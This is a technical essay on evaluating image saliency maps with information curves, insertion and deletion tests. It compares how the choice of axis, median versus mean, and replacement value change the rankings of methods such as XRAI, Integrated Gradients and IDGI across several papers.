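|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compact | 5% | 20 kB | 0.20 | 75% |
| Scattered | 5% | 38 kB | 0.38 | 80% |
| Compact | 12% | 38 kB | 0.38 | 92% |
| Scattered | 2% | 20 kB | 0.20 | 50% |

At 5% of the area, the scattered map scores higher, 80% to 75%, but its file is nearly twice as large. At equal file size, the compact map scores higher at both levels, 75% to 50% and 92% to 80%. The top two rows alone are not enough to establish this. If restoring more of the compact region had added nothing, the compact map would still score 75% at an information level of 0.38, behind the scattered map.

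The scattered file is larger because its pixels are harder to predict. *Reflections on Shannon Information* (2016), a paper on measuring the information in images, describes WebP's lossless mode as a form of predictive coding followed by further compression. The encoder predicts each pixel from its neighbours and stores only the error. The predictions are fairly good inside a sharp region or a blurred one. A lone sharp pixel on a blurred background is hard to predict, and it also makes the predictions for the pixels after it worse. A half-restored image with sharp pixels scattered everywhere could even produce a larger file than the original, and the ratio would then exceed 1 because the definition does not cap it.

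File size therefore measures how predictable the pixels are to a compression program, which isn't the same as how useful they are to a classifier. Suppose a model recognises leopards by their spotted coats. The coat has fine contrast and takes many bytes to store, whereas a smooth patch of sky takes few. A map that correctly marks the coat has to recover enough of the score to make up for those bytes. Random noise is the extreme case, as it compresses worst and carries no evidence.

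The measure also depends on the software. *Reflections on Shannon Information* reports that turning an image by 90 or 180 degrees before compression can change the file size considerably, because the encoder processes the pixels in a fixed direction. The SIC is probably affected less than this suggests, since it divides one file size by another for the same photograph in the same orientation. Division also removes most of the large difference in file size between busy and plain photographs. That paper's test images ranged from 0.1 to 5.6 bits per pixel in lossless WebP.

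The argument from clutter is the more doubtful of the two, because it concerns how easily people read a map. If a network relies on scattered pixels, a faithful map will be scattered too, and using file size as the horizontal axis will lower its score. PAIR's *Saliency Library*, where the Google researchers released their code for the curves, describes them as a "human independent metric". This is accurate in that nobody has to label an image or judge a heatmap, but the choice of horizontal axis rests partly on a view about what people find readable.

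Kapishnikov and colleagues have a separate reason for preferring regions, which does concern faithfulness. They built artificial classifiers with only two input pixels, whose output is 1 when both pixels have the value 127 and at most about one half elsewhere. Both pixels matter equally around that peak, but Integrated Gradients gave one of them a value of zero in some runs because it adds up gradients from parts of the function far from the peak. The sum over both pixels stayed correct. They also found that totals over whole objects were more reliable than single pixels on real photographs. This is a good argument for an attribution method that adds up pixel values within regions, as XRAI does, but not for a test that favours regions, because a neutral axis should also show whether the regional map is more accurate.

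Later researchers have changed the horizontal axis where file size made little sense. In *Contrastive Integrated Gradients*, Vu, Vo and colleagues (2025) explain classifiers for microscope slides of tissue. These slides are so large that the software cuts them into patches and works with a list of numbers for each patch. Their version of the curve starts with patches from slides of the opposite class, such as healthy tissue, and replaces them with patches from the slide under study, highest-ranked first. The horizontal axis is the sequence of steps, from the single top-ranked patch up to 99% of the slide. They chose this axis because one or two tumour patches can flip the prediction for a whole slide, so most of the change happens at the very start. Since compression plays no part, the method favours neither compact nor scattered maps.

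### Settings that the definition leaves open

Kapishnikov and colleagues don't specify the type or strength of the blur, the series of thresholds or the number of bins. Anyone reproducing the curve has to choose these settings or use an existing implementation, and PAIR's library includes a worked notebook. With 25 thresholds, each map needs 25 runs of the classifier and 25 compressions, plus one of each for the intact image.

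The blur affects both axes. A weak blur raises the recovered share before the map has any effect, and it leaves a larger file. The blur can be a Gaussian filter, a local average, or a smooth interpolation between a sparse sample of the original pixels. Interpolation keeps the sampled pixels exact, so if the sample is random, the score depends slightly on which pixels are drawn. Comparing two maps fairly then requires using the same sample for both.

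Even a heavily blurred photograph takes up some bytes, so the information level doesn't start at zero. Several papers correct for this. *Geometrically Guided Integrated Gradients* (2022) measures the information in each bokeh image relative to the fully blurred one, and *DEX-AR* (2026), which explains models that produce text about images, gives an explicit formula:

$$u'_t = \frac{\mathrm{size}(B_t) - \mathrm{size}(\tilde{I})}{\mathrm{size}(I) - \mathrm{size}(\tilde{I})}$$

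*DEX-AR* starts from a uniform canvas in the dataset's average colour instead of a blurred image, but the rescaling works in the same way. If the blurred photograph in the earlier example takes up 10 kB, rescaling lowers the compact map's information level at 5% of the area from 0.20 to 0.11, and the scattered map's from 0.38 to 0.31. The scattered map's level rises from 1.9 to 2.8 times the compact map's. Rescaling changes the shape of the curve as well as its starting point, so areas under the curve computed with and without it aren't comparable.

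The vertical axis has the same gap at the bottom, because the blurred copy can already score above zero. Suppose the intact image scores 0.9, the blurred copy 0.3 and a bokeh image 0.6. The recovered share is 0.6/0.9, or 0.67, and the blurred copy alone accounts for half of it. Subtracting the blurred copy's score from the numerator and denominator would give 0.5. The 2019 definition doesn't subtract it, so every map, including a random one, gets credit for the score of the blurred copy.

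The recovered share can fall as more pixels come back, for example from 0.7 to 0.5 when a rival object comes into focus. A tester can leave the dip in the curve or carry the highest share so far forward so that the curve never falls. The второй version is smoother and always at least as high, but it hides the fact that the map ranked harmful pixels too early. Some images give almost no useful reading, either because the model barely recognises them when intact or because it recognises them just as well when blurred. Skipping them makes the curve cleaner, but the score then describes only photographs on which the model is confident and needs the detail.

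### The scores for nine maps

Kapishnikov and colleagues scored nine kinds of saliency map on ImageNet validation images, using two networks, ResNet50 and Inception. The nine include plain Integrated Gradients with three choices of reference image (black and white together, four random images, or black alone). Two others are controls that ignore the model, one made by an edge detector and one filled with random values.

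| Map | SIC, ResNet50 | SIC, Inception | AIC, ResNet50 | AIC, Inception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.749 | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.760 | 0.703 | 0.727 | 0.724 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.575 | 0.601 | 0.579 | 0.634 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random | 0.623 | 0.595 | 0.636 | 0.638 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.515 | 0.530 | 0.527 | 0.576 |
| Gradient | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.532 | 0.543 |
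| Gradient times input | 0.315 | 0.298 | 0.392 | 0.409 |
| Edge detector | 0.473 | 0.403 | 0.552 | 0.514 |
| Random | 0.445 | 0.278 | 0.473 | 0.401 |

XRAI and Grad-CAM, the two methods that mark regions, score above 0.70 in every column, and no other method scores above 0.64. Grad-CAM beats XRAI on SIC with ResNet50, 0.760 to 0.749, while XRAI leads the other three columns by 0.017, 0.003 and 0.001. The table gives no measure of spread, so we can't tell whether the leads of 0.001 and 0.003 would hold on a different sample of photographs. The caption of the accompanying plots presents XRAI as ahead of all other methods, which is true of the two columns plotted (SIC for Inception and AIC for ResNet50) but not of SIC for ResNet50.

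More troubling, the control maps sometimes score higher than actual saliency methods. With ResNet50, random maps beat gradient times input by 0.445 to 0.315 on SIC and 0.473 to 0.392 on AIC. With Inception, gradient times input is ahead, but only by 0.020 on SIC and 0.008 on AIC. The edge detector, which does not use the network, scores 0.552 on AIC with ResNet50, higher than plain gradients (0.532) and black-reference Integrated Gradients (0.527).

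Kapishnikov and colleagues observe that random maps do poorly at every information level, and conclude that the recovered score depends on which pixels the map selects, not on the blurry background. The large gap between random maps and the best methods supports the claim that selection matters. But random maps on ResNet50 still get more than half of Grad-CAM's SIC, so part of every score comes from the background, from scattered pixels that any map would restore, or from both. A map computed from the network's own gradients also scores below a random one, which should not happen if only selection mattered.

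They don't explain that result. One possibility is that gradient times input really does pick worse pixels than chance, since it ignores pixels close to zero and its values are noisy. Another is that random pixels suit the test because they sample the whole object evenly, and a network may recognise a shape more easily from evenly scattered sharp dots than from clumps of them. The scores can't separate these explanations, but a control that moved the gradient map's clumps to random places would help.

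Kapishnikov and colleagues compare the SIC to the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard way to judge a classifier across all its possible thresholds. The area under either curve summarizes a range of thresholds, but random maps show a limit to the comparison. Guessing gives an average ROC area of 0.5 whatever the data, while a random map scored an SIC of 0.445 on ResNet50 and 0.278 on Inception. An SIC of 0.50 would therefore be barely better than chance on ResNet50 and far better than chance on Inception, so a score published without a random control is hard to interpret.

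SIC separates the maps more widely than AIC. On Inception, for example, the scores run from 0.278 to 0.720 on SIC and from 0.401 to 0.727 on AIC. SIC's use of the median probably explains part of this. When the model recognises 30% of the images in a bin, accuracy is 0.3, but the median recovered share may be close to zero because the model fails on most of the images. Once it succeeds on a clear majority, the median jumps towards 1. Weak maps therefore tend to look weaker on SIC, and a wider gap between two methods doesn't mean that SIC is more precise than AIC.

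The choice of reference image made a large difference to Integrated Gradients. Its SIC on ResNet50 was 0.515 with a black reference and 0.623 with four random ones. Using black and white together did better than random references only for SIC on Inception, by 0.006. Kapishnikov and colleagues still chose the black-and-white pair for XRAI because it gives the same map every time and needs two passes instead of four.

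### Agreement with the eye and with object outlines

To validate the curves, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the rankings with how the maps look. On a photograph of two Norfolk terriers, with the top 20% of the area restored, the edge detector picked out much of the background and Integrated Gradients produced grainy pictures. XRAI marked both dogs, and the network classified the resulting bokeh image correctly. The researchers take the match between such pictures and the scores as a sign that the framework works, but only the correct classification is evidence about the model. The visual comparison relies on a judgement that tidy maps of dogs look right, and a test that favours connected regions would tend to score such maps highly whether or not they were faithful.

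The argument for ranking every region is more persuasive. If a network recognises a husky partly by the snow around it, a map can score higher on the curve for ranking the snow second.

They also tested five of the methods on localisation, using ImageNet photographs with object outlines. In the table below, AUC measures how well a map ranks pixels on the object above pixels off it. F1 balances how much of the object the map covers against how much it marks by mistake. The mean absolute error is the average difference between the map and the outline. Higher AUC and F1 are better, as is a lower error.

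| Map | AUC | F1 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.836 | 0.786 | 0.149 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.715 | 0.194 |
| Integrated Gradients, black and white | 0.729 | 0.681 | 0.216 |
| Integrated Gradients, black | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.219 |
| Integrated Gradients, four random | 0.709 | 0.674 | 0.223 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues call these rankings similar to those from their curves and suggest that the curves could replace localisation tests where nobody has outlined the objects. The two region methods do score above Integrated Gradients on both tests, but otherwise the similarity is loose. Using four random references gave the best version of Integrated Gradients in three of the four SIC and AIC columns, but the worst on the localisation test's AUC and error. XRAI leads Grad-CAM by 0.094 on AUC, whereas the two were nearly level on the information curves. The comparison also leaves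 out plain gradients, gradient times input and both control maps, so it can't help explain the strangest entries in the earlier table.

Even a closer match would have been evidence about localisation, not faithfulness. XRAI also has an advantage on this test that is unrelated to the network. It builds its maps from segments whose borders usually follow the edges in the photograph, so the maps tend to fit an object's outline whenever Integrated Gradients highlights roughly the right area.

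### Side by side with insertion

SIC and insertion both start with a blurred photograph and restore its pixels in the map's order, so the bokeh images can be identical to those in an insertion test that uses the same blur. Some insertion tests are even more similar to SIC. *FRInGe* (2026), for example, rescales the target class score to 0 for the blurred image and 1 for the original, but it still measures progress by the fraction of pixels. SIC and these tests still differ in how they count the revealed pixels and how they combine the images.

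| | Softmax information curve | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal axis | File size of the bokeh image divided by that of the original | Fraction of pixels revealed |
| Vertical axis | Softmax score divided by the original score | Target class score, usually without rescaling |
| Combining images | Median in each bin, then one area for the dataset | One area for each image, then the mean |
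| Cost of a scattered pixel | Usually more than a pixel in a connected region | The same as any other pixel |
| Effect of a few failed images | Often none, because of the median | Lowers the mean |
| Extra choices | Thresholds, bins and compression format | Number of pixels per step |

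## Why softmax information curve scores differ between papers

A 2019 paper reported an SIC score of 0.530 for Integrated Gradients with a black reference image on an Inception network. *IDGI* (Yang, Wang and Bilgic, 2023) reported 0.087 for the same method. *Strengthening Interpretability* (Singhi and Kumari, 2024) repeated the 2023 experiments and got 0.016. All three papers used ImageNet validation photographs and measured information by compressed file size.

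The papers used different versions of Inception, but that can't fully explain the difference in scores. On ResNet50-V2, which the 2019 and 2023 papers both name, the score fell from 0.515 to 0.077. The highest SIC that Yang and colleagues report for that network is 0.210, less than half of the 0.445 that a random map scored in 2019. The 2023 paper doesn't include a random map, but one would probably also have scored far lower there, since otherwise every method in that paper would be worse than noise.

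### Which settings changed

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception network | Inception, citing the 2014 design | InceptionV3, TensorFlow | InceptionV3, PyTorch |
| Images | ImageNet validation set, selection not given | Correctly classified images only, 33,000 to 39,000 per network | As in 2023 |
| Blur | Not given | Gaussian, radius of 20 pixels | As in 2023 |
| Thresholds per image | Not given | 25 | As in 2023 |
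| Bins | Not given | 100 | As in 2023 |
| Steps for Integrated Gradients | Not given | 200 | 128 |
| SIC on Inception | 0.530 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| SIC on ResNet50-V2 | 0.515 | 0.077 | 0.005 |

The 2019 column has so many gaps that any explanation of the first drop is partly guesswork. A weaker blur in 2019 could well be a cause, since it would have raised even the random map's score. The drop may also depend on how each group drew the curve, including whether it carried the highest recovered share forward and whether it skipped empty bins or counted them as zero. The papers don't describe these choices. Yang and colleagues reused the 2019 code to compute the information level, but they may have built the rest of the curve differently.

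Papers may rank the pixels differently. Integrated Gradients gives each pixel three values, one per colour channel, and the tester has to combine them. PAIR's library can do this for display by adding either the absolute values or the signed ones. A pixel with values of 5, −5 and 0 gets 10 by the first rule and 0 by the second, which moves it from near the top of the order to the middle. The same functions clip the largest values at a chosen percentile, and clipping at the 99th would leave about 500 pixels of a standard input tied for first place. None of the three papers says which rule it used for scoring.

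The drop from 2023 to 2024 is easier to investigate because both papers also report insertion scores, which involve no compression, blur or bins. The insertion score of Integrated Gradients on InceptionV3 fell from 0.348 to 0.135, so the maps or the networks must have changed, whether or not the computation of the softmax information curve also changed.

At least one network, ResNet50V2, changed between the two papers. Both papers give the insertion score with and without dividing by the intact image's probability. Dividing the unnormalized score by the normalized one gives a rough estimate of the network's confidence on intact images. For ResNet50V2, this estimate is about 0.96 in the 2023 paper and 0.41 in the 2024 paper. A likely reason is that the two software libraries use "V2" differently. In TensorFlow it names a revised architecture, while in PyTorch it names a newer set of weights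 for the original one. For InceptionV3, the estimates are close, at 0.89 and 0.84, so confidence doesn't explain the drop for that network.

Scores differ even between papers from the same group. In *Guided Integrated Gradients*, Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) reported 0.499 for Integrated Gradients with black and white references on Inception_v2, while the group's 2019 paper reported 0.601 on Inception. XRAI's score rose from 0.720 to 0.736 between the two papers. Because the scores moved in opposite directions, no single correction factor could make the two papers' scores comparable.

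### Noisy medians at low information levels

Yang and colleagues found that the curve was erratic at its left end, where information levels are low. With 25 thresholds and about 35,000 photographs, each attribution method produces about 875,000 bokeh images, an average of 8,750 for each of the 100 bins. Few of these images land in the lowest bins, because their files are rarely that small.

The median of a handful of images is unstable, especially when most recovered shares are close to either 0 or 1. Suppose that, at some information level, the model recovers its score on 40% of images and fails on the rest. With 1,001 images in the bin, the median will almost certainly be near 0. With five images, there is a 32% chance that three or more are successes, which would put the median near 1.

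The area under the curve gives a bin with few images as much weight as one with 20,000. With 100 bins, a single false jump from 0 to 1 in one bin adds about 0.01 to the area. Three such jumps could produce the gap between Integrated Gradients (0.087) and Guided Integrated Gradients (0.061) on InceptionV3.

The median causes a different problem for weak maps. In Singhi and Kumari's main results, 10 of the 60 file-size SIC scores are exactly 0.005. The trapezoid rule gives this area for a 100-point curve that stays at 0 until it rises to 1 at the last point. So 0.005 is probably the lowest possible score, which a map gets whenever the typical image recovers none of its softmax score until it is almost complete.

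On VGG16, three methods score at that floor: Integrated Gradients, its guided version and Blur Integrated Gradients, which starts from a blurred image instead of a black one. Their AICs are 0.041, 0.029 and 0.077. The network recognised some of the bokeh images, and more of them with the blur method, but the median does not reflect this.

### Structural similarity instead of file size

To fill the bins more evenly, Yang and colleagues replaced file size with multi-scale structural similarity (MS-SSIM), a standard measure of how alike two images look. It compares the bokeh image with the original in small windows. For one window, let $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$ be the variances of the pixel values in the two images, $\sigma_{xy}$ their covariance, and $C$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. The comparison of contrast and structure is

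$$cs = \frac{2\sigma_{xy} + C}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + C}$$

A window with identical content scores 1. If blur has removed all the detail from a richly textured window, the covariance is zero and the score is close to 0. MS-SSIM averages these values over the image, halves the resolution and repeats the comparison, usually at five scales. It then combines the results:

$$\mathrm{MS\text{-}SSIM} = l_M^{\,w_M} \prod_{m=1}^{M} cs_m^{\,w_m}$$

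Here $cs_m$ is the average at scale $m$, $l_M$ compares average brightness at the coarsest scale, and the exponents $w_m$ weight the scales. The bokeh images spread more evenly over this axis, and the curves were much smoother.

A simple case suggests why. Take a photograph with texture everywhere and a blur that leaves each window flat. If a map restores one compact quarter of the image, a quarter of the windows score 1 and the rest score about 0, so the average at the finest scale is 0.25. Likeness rises in step with the restored area. If the same number of pixels lie scattered at random, both the covariance and the variance of the bokeh image are a quarter of the original variance, and every window scores

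$$\frac{2 \times 0.25}{1 + 0.25} = 0.40$$

Like file size, structural similarity can give scattered pixels a higher information score than compact ones, so using it for the axis instead doesn't necessarily remove the preference for compact maps.

Yang and colleagues call the new version more precise, and its curves are smoother, which supports the claim if precision means less noise. But the new version uses MS-SSIM to measure how closely the image must resemble the original for the model to recover its prediction, whereas the file-size version measures how few bytes the model needs. The designers of MS-SSIM built it to match human judgements of image quality, and a classifier may depend on details that people barely notice. A tiny, carefully chosen change to an image can reverse a classifier's answer while leaving the structural similarity close to 1.

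### Rankings that change with the axis

Yang and colleagues introduced the new axis to test their own method, Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI). It modifies any method that adds up gradients along a path. At each step, Integrated Gradients multiplies a pixel's gradient by the change in that pixel. IDGI instead takes the change in the model's output over the step and divides it among the pixels in proportion to their squared gradients:

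$$\mathrm{IDGI}_i = \sum_j \frac{g_{j,i}^2}{\sum_k g_{j,k}^2}\left[f(x_{j+1}) - f(x_j)\right]$$

Here $g_{j,i}$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at step $j$. The reasoning is that only movement along the gradient changes the output, so credit for any other movement is noise. Suppose two pixels have gradients of 3 and 1 and both brighten by 0.1, which raises the output by 0.4. Integrated Gradients assigns them 0.30 and 0.10, while IDGI assigns them 0.36 and 0.04.

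In the 2023 paper, adding IDGI raised the SIC of all three path methods on all 11 networks, on both axes. The order of the three original methods was much less stable. These are their SICs on InceptionV3:

| Method | File size | File size, with IDGI | MS-SSIM | MS-SSIM, with IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.087 | 0.294 | 0.211 | 0.287 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.061 | 0.286 | 0.215 | 0.285 |
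| Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.171 | 0.232 | 0.214 | 0.276 |

The blur method scores almost three times as high as the guided method when the curve uses file size. Switching to MS-SSIM moves the guided method from last to first and puts the three original methods within 0.004 of each other.

Guided Integrated Gradients changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first, to keep the path away from steep regions that add noise. Its inventors reported that it beat Integrated Gradients on SIC for all three ImageNet networks they tested. Later results conflict with theirs and with each other. The 2026 row below comes from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), which reports AIC but not SIC.

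| Year | Score | Horizontal axis | ImageNet networks on which the guided method beats Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | SIC | File size | 3 of 3 |
| 2023 | SIC | File size | 1 of 11 |
| 2023 | SIC | MS-SSIM | 11 of 11 |
| 2024 | SIC | File size | 0 of 10, with 4 ties |
| 2024 | SIC | MS-SSIM | 0 of 10 |
| 2026 | AIC | MS-SSIM | 0 of 6 |

Noise in a few sparse bins would not produce such lopsided counts. In 2023, the maps, blur and thresholds stayed the same, so changing the axis alone reversed the order on 10 networks. The choice of axis can't explain why the guided method scored higher with MS-SSIM on every network in 2023 and on none in 2024.

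The reference image may affect the scores, because the inventors used both black and white references for their SIC table and the later papers used black alone. The guided method is also numerically fragile. Singhi and Kumari got very different maps when they ran the same computation on a GPU and on a CPU.

### The 2024 re-run of IDGI

Singhi and Kumari set out to check whether IDGI improves every method on every network. The published code contained the method but not the full evaluation, so they wrote much of the scoring code themselves. They tested ten of the eleven networks, leaving out Xception to save computation.

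By file size, IDGI raised the SIC in 26 of 30 comparisons and lowered it in four:

| Network and method | File size | File size, with IDGI | MS-SSIM | MS-SSIM, with IDGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet152V2, Integrated Gradients | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.221 | 0.221 |
| MobileNetV2, Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.362 | 0.348 | 0.173 | 0.184 |
| ResNet50V2, Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.425 | 0.408 | 0.207 | 0.214 |
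| ResNet101V2, Blur Integrated Gradients | 0.588 | 0.570 | 0.269 | 0.283 |

With MS-SSIM, IDGI improved 29 of the 30 scores and tied on the other. The re-run therefore supports the claim that IDGI usually raises the scores, but not that it always does. On the three blur comparisons, IDGI slightly lowered the insertion scores, which agrees with the file-size results.

Singhi and Kumari note that the four exceptions involve networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, and suggest that these connections may interact with IDGI. This seems doubtful, because IDGI raised the guided method's SIC on ResNet101V2 from 0.015 to 0.470, and that network has the same residual connections whichever saliency method is used.

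The score without IDGI is also unusually high in all four exceptions. Integrated Gradients scored 0.260 on ResNet152V2 but only 0.025 on ResNet101V2, a very similar network. The blur method scored 0.588 on ResNet101V2 and 0.113 on ResNet152V2. It also scored 0.336 on VGG19 but 0.005 on VGG16, although the 2023 scores for those two networks were 0.098 and 0.082. An inconsistency in how the re-run produced some of the maps could explain these differences, so the four exceptions are weak evidence against IDGI.

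Scores also depend on the number of steps along the path, which is a setting of the attribution method and not of the curve. IDGI approximates the model's output as a straight line within each step, which becomes less accurate as the steps get longer. On ResNet152V2, Integrated Gradients with IDGI scored 0.079 below plain Integrated Gradients with 64 steps and 0.020 below it with 128. IDGI might have caught up with the 200 steps used in the original experiment. On ResNet50V2, going from 64 to 128 steps raised the SIC with IDGI from 0.028 to 0.075, while plain Integrated Gradients stayed at 0.005.

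### What the file-size axis rewards

The 2023 results make it possible to see how much the axis and the median each contribute to a method's apparent advantage. This table shows how many times higher Integrated Gradients scored on InceptionV3 after the researchers added IDGI:

| | File size | MS-SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| SIC (median recovered share) | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| AIC (mean accuracy) | 1.7 | 1.3 |

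IDGI raised the insertion score by a factor of 1.4. It looks more than three times as good only when file size is combined with the median. Singhi and Kumari observed that IDGI's maps look more like patches and highlight edges less. Such maps should compress well, so part of the gain measured by file size may come from their shape rather than a better choice of pixels.

Blur Integrated Gradients shows a similar effect. In 2023 tests on 11 networks, it scored higher than Integrated Gradients on all 11 when the curve's axis measured information by file size, but on only five when the axis used MS-SSIM. Both results used the same bokeh images, so the change of axis caused the six reversals. The blur method's maps probably mark smoother regions, which take fewer bytes to store. The method lost on all 11 networks by insertion score, but that test also replaced the blurred canvas with a black one.

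Measuring information by file size can also hide a serious ranking error. Suppose clear sky fills 30% of a photograph of a bird. Restoring the blurred sky adds few bytes because it barely changes the image, so a map that ranks the whole sky above the bird gets nearly the same SIC as a map that ranks the bird first. Insertion would give the sky-first map a much lower score, because its curve would stay flat for the first 30% of the pixels. MS-SSIM has the same problem as file size, since blurred sky already resembles the original.

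Camera noise creates the opposite problem. Random grain compresses badly but may have almost no effect on a classifier, especially if the software shrinks the photograph first. In a grainy photograph, restoring a plain wall can therefore move the curve as far along the information axis as restoring an object the model relies on.

### Variants in recent papers

Recent papers have changed these curves further. Myana and colleagues combine AIC with MS-SSIM, as the 2023 paper did, but report much higher scores. Integrated Gradients scored 0.684 on their ResNet101, against 0.235 on ResNet101V2 in 2023. The insertion scores for the same two networks are close, at 0.395 and 0.377, so the higher AIC probably comes from how the researchers computed the curve rather than from much better maps.

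They plot how AIC varies from image to image, so they must have computed an area for each image, whereas the 2019 definition pools all the images into one curve. IDGI scored higher than Integrated Gradients on five of their six networks but lower on ResNet101 (0.657 against 0.684). The ranges for their own method and its strongest rival overlap substantially, and their method leads by only 0.44% on average across AIC, insertion and deletion.

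Vu and colleagues adapted the curves to microscope slides. They call their versions MIL-SIC and MIL-AIC, after multiple-instance learning, which classifies a slide from its patches. They score only slides that contain a tumour, so their curves don't test explanations of healthy slides, and comparing them with an SIC for photographs would mean little.

*DEX-AR* keeps compressed file size but replaces the softmax score with perplexity, which measures how unlikely the correct answer is under a language model. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every word in the answer a probability of 1, and 2 when it gives each word a probability of one half. The paper rescales perplexity between its values for the hidden image and the full image, so that a larger area under the curve is better. It calls the result a perplexity information curve, or PIC, an abbreviation that other papers use for SIC and AIC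 together.

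## How the replacement value changes the ranking

Insertion and deletion scores depend on the replacement value a tester gives each removed pixel, though not on file size. A vision transformer, which reads an image as a sequence of patches, can skip some patches instead, but testers usually replace pixels there too. Every common replacement either leaves some of the original evidence in the image or adds new evidence.

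| Replacement | What it leaves or adds |
|---|---|
| Black | Leaves dark pixels almost unchanged and adds hard-edged dark patches |
| Mean colour | Leaves pixels near the mean almost unchanged and adds flat patches |
| Random noise | Hides colour and shape but adds a grainy texture that differs from draw to draw |
| Blur | Removes fine detail but leaves broad colours and shapes |
| Local shuffling | Keeps the colours of an area but scrambles their arrangement |
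| Inpainting | Adds plausible content guessed from the rest of the image, which may include the evidence the tester wanted to remove |

Switching the replacement value alone can change which method ranks first. In 2024, *From Flexibility to Manipulation* compared three attribution methods on handwritten digits, using a deletion test in which lower is better. With uniform noise as the replacement, plain gradients came first with 20.23 and layer-wise relevance propagation came last with 25.19. With blur, layer-wise relevance propagation came first with 19.31, ahead of plain gradients with 22.96. On ImageNet, plain gradients stayed first of the three even under settings that the researchers had chosen to favour the other two, although that test used only 100 images.

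A replacement value that seems neutral may also have a meaning in the data. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied classifiers for maps of defects on semiconductor wafers, where black marks the background outside the wafer. When they filled removed pixels with zeros, a small vision transformer explained by its own attention weights had a deletion score of 0.211, while three other networks explained by Grad-CAM scored between 0.432 and 0.525. The order reversed when they used blur instead. Each score depends on both the network and the explanation method, so the reversal may come from how the networks react to blur rather than from the saliency maps.

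The replacement can also change the maps. To explain a network that detects floods in satellite radar images, Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, altered the images one patch at a time and recorded the effect. They filled the patch with the minimum value, replaced it with another patch or shuffled its pixels, and the resulting maps sometimes contradicted one another. Calm water looks dark on radar, so filling a patch with the minimum value may make it look flooded.

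### Why a linear model has no single best map

It is hard to see why the replacement value matters so much in a deep network, so Picard and colleagues started with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Its output is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Let $v_j$ be the value that replaces pixel $j$. Removing pixel $j$ lowers the output by $w_j(x_j - v_j)$, regardless of which other pixels have already been removed.

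The loss from the first pixel removed counts in all $d$ readings of the deletion curve, the loss from the second in $d-1$ of them, and so on. With $u_i$ as the pixel removed at step $i$, the sum of the readings is

$$\mathrm{Deletion} = d\,f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{d}(d-i+1)\,w_{u_i}(x_{u_i} - v_{u_i})$$

The sum is lowest when the largest losses get the largest multipliers. The best order therefore ranks the pixels by $w_j(x_j - v_j)$, from largest to smallest, so it depends on $v$.

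With zero as the replacement, the best order follows $w_j x_j$. Four attribution methods produce that order on a linear model:

- Gradient times input is $w_j x_j$ by definition.
- Occlusion, which removes one pixel and records the drop, also gives $w_j x_j$.
- Integrated Gradients with a black reference image gives $w_j x_j$ again, because the gradient is $w_j$ everywhere along the path. (Picard and colleagues have an extra factor of one half, which is a slip but doesn't affect the order.)
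- RISE averages the output over random masks that leave pixel $j$ visible. If each of the other pixels is visible half the time, the result is $b + \tfrac{1}{2}w \cdot x + \tfrac{1}{2}w_j x_j$, and only the last term differs between pixels.

Plain gradients give only $w_j$, so they can rank a heavily weighted pixel first even if it is already black and removing it doesn't change the model's output.

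The second case in the paper adds random noise to a pixel instead of setting it to zero. The noise is uniform between 0 and 1, so it raises the pixel by one half on average and changes the expected output by $+\tfrac{1}{2}w_j$. Picard and colleagues conclude that plain gradients and SmoothGrad are now both optimal. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, so it also gives $w_j$ here.

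Their proof has the sign the wrong way round. Added noise raises the output most at the pixels with the largest weights, so removing those pixels first gives the highest possible deletion score, which is the worst one. The best order starts with the smallest weight. Plain gradients would be optimal if the noise were subtracted. (The proof for zero replacement also drops a minus sign, but its conclusion is correct.)

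An example with three pixels is enough to check this. The weights are 4, 2 and 1, the pixel values are 0.2, 0.9 and 0.6, and the constant is 0, so the intact output is 3.2. The table gives the expected sum of the three readings, and lower is better.

| Removal order | Zero | Noise added | Noise subtracted | Pixel replaced by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 3 (gradient times input) | **2.0** | 17.1 | 2.1 | 9.5 |
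| 1, 2, 3 (plain gradients) | 3.0 | 18.1 | **1.1** | 11.5 |
| 3, 2, 1 (smallest weight first) | 3.4 | **15.1** | 4.1 | 8.9 |
| 2, 3, 1 (Integrated Gradients, grey reference) | 2.2 | 15.6 | 3.6 | **8.2** |

Under zero replacement, for example, gradient times input removes pixel 2 first, and the output falls from 3.2 to 1.4, then to 0.6 and 0. Plain gradients remove pixel 1 first, which is nearly black, and this lowers the output only to 2.4.

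A different map scores best in each column, so the paper's main point still holds despite the error. Even for a model with nothing hidden in it, no map is best under every replacement value.

The last column matters because the paper's experiments replace pixels with noise, whereas its proof adds noise to them. Uniform replacement noise averages one half, so the best order follows $w_j(x_j - \tfrac{1}{2})$. Replacing pixels with normal noise that has a mean of zero gives, on average, the same best order as replacing them with zero. The proof therefore doesn't predict which methods should score best in the noise tests on real networks.

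The formula also shows that a method can gain an advantage by using the same replacement as the test. Integrated Gradients gives $w_j(x_j - v_j)$, the best possible order, whenever its reference image is the same as the replacement. Blücher and colleagues tested for this effect on a real network with Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many random selections of the other patches. They computed the values with four replacements and tested each version with all four. Matching replacements gave the best score or came within 0.002 of it. The largest drop from a mismatch was about 0.07 in symmetric relevance gain. In their main comparison, Shapley values scored 0.47 with a matching replacement and 0.40 with the worst alternative, still ahead of layer-wise relevance propagation at 0.35.

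### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

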